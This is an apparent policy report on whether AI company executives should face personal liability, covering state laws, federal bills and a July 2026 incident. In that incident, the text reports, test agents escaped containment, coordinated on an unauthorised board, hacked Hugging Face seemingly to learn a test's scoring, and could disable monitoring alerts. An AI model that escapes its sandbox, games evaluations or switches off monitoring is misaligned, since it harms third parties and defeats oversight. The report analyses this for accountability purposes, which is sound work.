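A chief executive who chooses his company's release date can't blame the deadline for what follows, but hardly any American AI law holds him personally responsible. The states that regulate frontier AI impose the duties on companies. In autumn 2026, members of Congress proposed penalties that could apply to individuals, and an investor in two frontier AI companies argued for something similar.

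### What state law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with every new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

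New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, so it covers much the same companies, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws.

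Neither the California law nor the New York law imposes a personal duty on the chief executive or any other officer. If a company ignores its published framework and releases a model early, the company pays any fine. In the early-release example, the company faced a $1 million fine and still expected a net gain of $499.9 million.

SB 53 does more for people who want to report a problem. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the company can't retaliate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and show the reports and the company's responses to their officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they don't have to show a report to an officer or director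 it accuses of wrongdoing. A chief executive who receives these reports will find it hard to claim later that nobody told them about a problem, but the law has no penalty for an executive who reads the reports and does nothing.

The protection is narrow. In the hospital case, the safety staff might have foreseen an attack that would close one hospital for a week. That could be very serious but still fall short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The staff would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there also depend on general labour law.

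California has added two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Hacking law and the missing intention

Prosecutors can already charge executives who commit crimes themselves. For an attack by AI agents, the obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but it mostly punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. If a company's AI agents break into another company's computers and nobody on the staff meant them to, it is hard to say whose intention counts.

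In August 2026, within weeks of the July attack on Hugging Face, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. In October, Johnson (2026) wrote in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that there was still no clear-cut answer.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, discussed the same difficulty at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human beings, could limit its use. He thought civil law was more adaptable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and victims can sue under state law. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so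 that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

Ohm's proposal would make the developer, in practice the company, strictly liable. Polinsky and Shavell recommend both strict liability for companies and a negligence rule for the people who work in them. Ohm's proposal includes the first rule but not the second.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired that hearing, has proposed a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would rewrite the hacking statute to cover AI agents. Hawley gave an example similar to the imaginary one in this report. If a recklessly made product crashes a hospital emergency room, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible."

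The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) sets out the main terms of the AI Agent Accountability Act. The Act distinguishes the operator, who puts an agent to work, from the developer, who built it. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would face both if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

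"Should have known" is a negligence standard. But when Hawley announced his plans the day before the hearing, he said the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove. A reckless designer sees a serious risk and carries on, whereas a negligent one misses a risk that a competent designer would have noticed. A court could reasonably order a negligent company to pay damages, but sending someone to prison for negligence is much more controversial, so it matters a lot which standard applies to the criminal offence.

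Murphy thinks a chief executive could go to prison under the bill. He said that companies and their executives must face punishment for hacking, and that executives could even go to jail if their products do damage. But the duties fall on "operators" and "developers", and none of the reported terms mentions a chief executive, a board or a head of safety. A developer is usually a company, which can't be imprisoned, so prosecutors would have to pick somebody inside it and show what that person did or failed to do. The easiest person to pick might be the engineer whose name is on the test, for the same reasons that Forkner was the only person tried over the 737 MAX.

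Hawley wants the existing criminal penalties for hacking to apply. A first offence of deliberately breaking into a computer and recklessly damaging it currently carries a maximum of five years in prison.

The bill is at an early stage. Hawley said in a press release on 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, that the senators "announced" it, while Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they introduced it. This Congress ends at the start of January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

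### The Sanders-Casar bill

A much more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist. Sanders unveiled the bill in September, as reported in Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A new cabinet-level agency would write the rules, monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

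According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, anyone who tries to violate or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it.

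This is the toughest personal penalty in any of the proposals, but it applies to any "person", not just executives. A junior researcher who helps train a forbidden model could face the same 20 years as the chief executive who ordered it. A sensible prosecutor would pursue the chief executive first, but the law itself does little to match responsibility to authority.

The mental standard is also unclear. Someone who "attempts" to get around a ban presumably does so on purpose, but a company might break the ban by accident because it is hard to tell what the ban covers. The summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet this definition, while a defence lawyer could point to tasks they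 still do badly. The alternative definition, a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear but would be extremely difficult to test for safely.

The pause is probably the more enforceable half of the bill, at least once the law says which models count as advanced. A company knows whether it is training a large model, so its chief executive can obey a pause. The other half requires chief executives to take reasonable care not to cross a boundary, which they can't do because nobody can locate it.

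### Bills that stop at the company

Other proposals target companies rather than individuals. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help outsiders sue the companies that build AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A victim like Hugging Face might benefit, because it was harmed by another company's models without being that company's customer.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office presented after the July attack, would fine companies up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency shutdown order. It generally covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. For a company at that threshold, refusing an order for 25 days could cost a year of that revenue. That is a serious penalty even without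 a personal one, and each further day of refusal would add to it. A much larger company could bear it more easily.

### The argument for personal liability

In an October Fortune article, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues that AI executives should face personal legal consequences when they knowingly endanger the public. Tsetis co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

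He argues that an AI executive can make billions from a decision that endangers everyone else, while the company pays a fine if it goes wrong, one that may be tiny compared with its value. He calls this kind of corporate responsibility just "an expense". He also points out that under existing law, an executive who harms investors by misstating revenue can be held personally responsible, while one who makes a reckless decision about safety risks very little.

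The rest of his case comes from his experience at Nutrafol, where he was legally responsible if a product caused harm, and this kept him awake at night. He says that personal exposure makes a leader worry about what is missing from the company's testing checklist. In his view, leaders in this position also make sure that bad news reaches them early and are more willing to turn down money.

Tsetis wants to punish executives who release a system despite knowing that it poses serious risks, underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators or the public. He does not want to punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

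The rule Tsetis proposes differs from the one he says worked on him. Under American food and drug law, which also covers supplements, prosecutors can convict a responsible executive without proving that he knew about the violation, as Park's case confirmed. That gives executives a very good reason to make sure they hear about problems early. A rule that mainly punishes leaders for what they knew could have the opposite effect, because it gives a nervous chief executive a reason to learn less. It would also allow the defence that Scrushy used at HealthSouth. If Tsetis wants AI executives to lose sleep as he did, he should propose a duty to find out about problems.

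He has financial reasons both to favor and to oppose personal penalties. As a shareholder in Anthropic and xAI, he would indirectly pay part of a fine on either company, but not a fine on its chief executive. However, the law he is asking for could slow down companies he has invested in. His experience also comes from a single business that succeeded, and founders who gave up because they feared personal liability are less likely to publish articles like his.

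Personal liability also has supporters outside the industry, including the economist Dean Baker and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre calls for strict, joint and several liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. "Joint and several" means that a victim can collect all the damages from any one of those responsible, so a developer could not avoid paying by blaming the customer who ran the model. Developers of systems that lacked one of the three properties would face lighter rules. Aguirre therefore uses liability partly to steer companies away from the most dangerous kind of system, which a fine after an accident does only weakly.

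### Objections

The most influential objection in Washington concerns competition with China. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed it at the September hearing. Rick Scott said the United States must "continue to be competitive with AI", and Joni Ernst did not want to fall behind. President Trump has also urged restraint in regulating AI for this reason.

Competition with China is a reasonable objection to the Sanders-Casar pause, which would stop American companies at once with no guarantee that diplomacy and export controls would stop everyone else. The objection is much weaker against a rule that forbids executives to hide dangerous incidents, because telling the truth about a failed test takes very little time. The senators were also arguing about whether to regulate at all. If Congress adopts a rule, competition with China doesn't settle whether the company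 or its chief executive should be penalized for breaking it.

Another objection is that the whole industry creates the danger, so punishing particular people or companies is unfair. OpenAI made a version of this argument about California's lawsuit. The argument has some force, since Anthropic and Meta had incidents too. But if every company loses control of its agents during testing, the public has more reason to want someone at each company to be responsible for preventing it.

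The fear that executives would record and disclose fewer incidents is more serious, as evidence from hospitals and air traffic control suggests. None of the proposals above includes an equivalent of the protection American pilots get when they promptly report their own mistakes.

Personal liability could also change who runs frontier AI companies. A careful person who worries about prison might refuse the job, and someone less worried might accept it. The effect would be worst under vague laws, since a careful person can accept a rule if it is clear how to comply. Nobody has measured this effect for AI executives.

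Senator Murphy's talk of jail could also mislead voters. If they hear that executives will go to prison, but the law then applies only to companies or engineers, they may believe the problem is solved when it isn't.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. The tests were supposed to run in isolation from the internet, but the agents, without human instruction, got out, entered parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then broke into Hugging Face.

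METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and published its findings in August. More than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of the agents carried out the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while Hugging Face, which ran its own investigation, described an attempt to get the answers. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the agents gained access to five customers' datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

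OpenAI chose to test hacking ability, built the environment meant to contain the agents and decided how closely to watch them. The details of the agents' behaviour were unexpected, but nobody outside the company had any control over the test conditions.

It is harder to say who had the authority to stop the test. Outsiders know most about who controls releases at OpenAI. The chief executive normally decides whether a model is fit for release, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt one. OpenAI wasn't releasing these models, so even a strong and independent committee could have used its power over releases perfectly and still not prevented the attack. A law that held executives responsible only for what they release would also fail to cover harm from unreleased models.

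What people at OpenAI knew is disputed. California alleges that the company ignored warning signs. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If most of them happened before July, somebody at OpenAI should have expected another. If most happened later, or OpenAI found them only afterwards by searching old records, the total is much weaker evidence of what its managers knew at the time. People at a company can also know something that its chief executive doesn't, since a report may stop two levels below him.

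The existing and proposed laws would pick out quite different parts of this story.

The most notorious AI accident of the year may have fallen outside the main reporting duty in SB 53, the country's first frontier safety law. Under that duty, OpenAI would have to report the accident only if it was a critical safety incident. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking, not of deception, so a lawyer could argue either way.

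The Hawley-Murphy bill fits better. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, because it was running its own agents. As developer, it could hardly deny knowing that they might be capable of hacking, since it was testing them for that. The case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. To hold an individual responsible, prosecutors would still need to show who had decided on the precautions and what that person knew or should have known. Gadinis's remedy would make this much easier by requiring a written record of who approved the test.

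The Sanders-Casar bill would have applied earlier. Under a pause, OpenAI might not have been allowed to develop the models at all, and the new agency would have supervised work to remove the models' ability to carry out unauthorised attacks. But the 20-year sentence is for breaking the ban or the pause. The bill does not clearly impose a personal penalty on a chief executive whose company obeyed both but tested a permitted model carelessly.

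Tsetis would ask whether a leader knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, underfunded the safety team, ignored its warnings or concealed the problem. These are good questions to ask about July, except for his emphasis on what the leader knew. An executive who never asked how OpenAI contained its agents might pass his test more easily than one who asked and received a worrying answer.

The daily fines in Lieu's bill would have been too small to matter. Even if OpenAI had violated the bill on three days, the ordinary maximum fine would have been $6 million.

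### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on 16 November. Including the Foundation brings OpenAI's governance structure into the case, because the Foundation is supposed to supervise the company. Altman sits on both boards but is not a defendant.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents.

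The claims rest on two laws much older than SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights shared by the whole community. Neither requires Bonta to prove that anybody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack, so he avoids the problem that arises under the federal hacking statute.

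The unfair competition penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident, the total for both defendants would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is nothing to a company that investors valued at $852 billion. But California courts have sometimes counted each deceptive message or each person who received one. If the court found that each defendant had misled a million users, the total would be $5 billion. The dispute over how to count may matter more than the figure in the statute.

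Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, return money it obtained improperly, and obey court orders to change its practices. Such orders could eventually create something like a personal duty for executives. If a judge orders OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, executives who know of the order and cause the company to disobey it risk being held in contempt of court. They would be held responsible for breaking a specific instruction they had received in advance, and no one would need to judge their character. But this could happen only after a first accident, a lawsuit and a ruling.

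*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports the same defence.

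Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyer who reads the complaint might well advise publishing less. Security chiefs complained about the same dilemma after the SolarWinds case.

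But the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, and an AI company that stopped disclosing could face the same accusation. The safest course for a company depends on whether disclosing or withholding information is more likely to get it sued. The suit could encourage openness if a judge treats the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as the main wrong and gives OpenAI credit for what it did publish. It will probably discourage openness if the published reports hurt OpenAI's defense more than the undisclosed incidents do.

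### How the laws and proposals compare

The British and Australian regimes and Park's case suggest tests for assessing a personal duty. This table applies them to the two state laws, the two bills and Tsetis's proposal.

| | Duty named in advance | Does the person liable have authority? | Standard of fault | Protection for reporting | Enforcement | Company liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
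| SB 53 (California) | Yes, for the company only | No individual is liable | Breach of a listed duty | Yes, for safety staff | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, for the company only | No individual is liable | Breach of a listed duty | Only under general labour law | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | For developers and operators, but no particular office | Depends on whom prosecutors charge | Developers: knew or should have known, and lacked reasonable safeguards. Operators: knew of the danger | None reported | Federal and state attorneys general | Criminal and civil |
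| Sanders-Casar bill | A ban on everyone | Not necessarily | Unclear, though "attempts" implies purpose | None in the sponsors' summary | A new federal agency enforces the ban | "Corporate death penalty" |
| Tsetis's proposal | For leaders, with no office specified | Yes, if it reaches whoever decided | Mostly knowledge | None, but hiding problems would be an offence | Left open | Yes, alongside the individual |

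The two laws already enacted set out the clearest duties but impose no personal liability, while the proposals that would impose it have the vaguest duties. None of the five specifies which officer must keep agents contained during a test. After another incident like the one in July, an investigator would therefore have to work out who was responsible from emails and people's memories. The British regulator did not have to do this in the TSB case.

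SB 53 comes closest to identifying who is responsible. It already requires large developers to describe their internal governance in their published frameworks and to report employees' warnings to directors every quarter. A short amendment could require each framework to name a person who approves dangerous tests and can stop them. Hawley and Murphy's standard of reasonable precautions could then apply to that person.

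Evidence would still be a problem, because an executive can't be held responsible for a test that nobody can reconstruct. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, said at Hawley's hearing that companies should be required to preserve their agents' written reasoning. He also wanted required evaluations during development and internal use, when the July attack happened.
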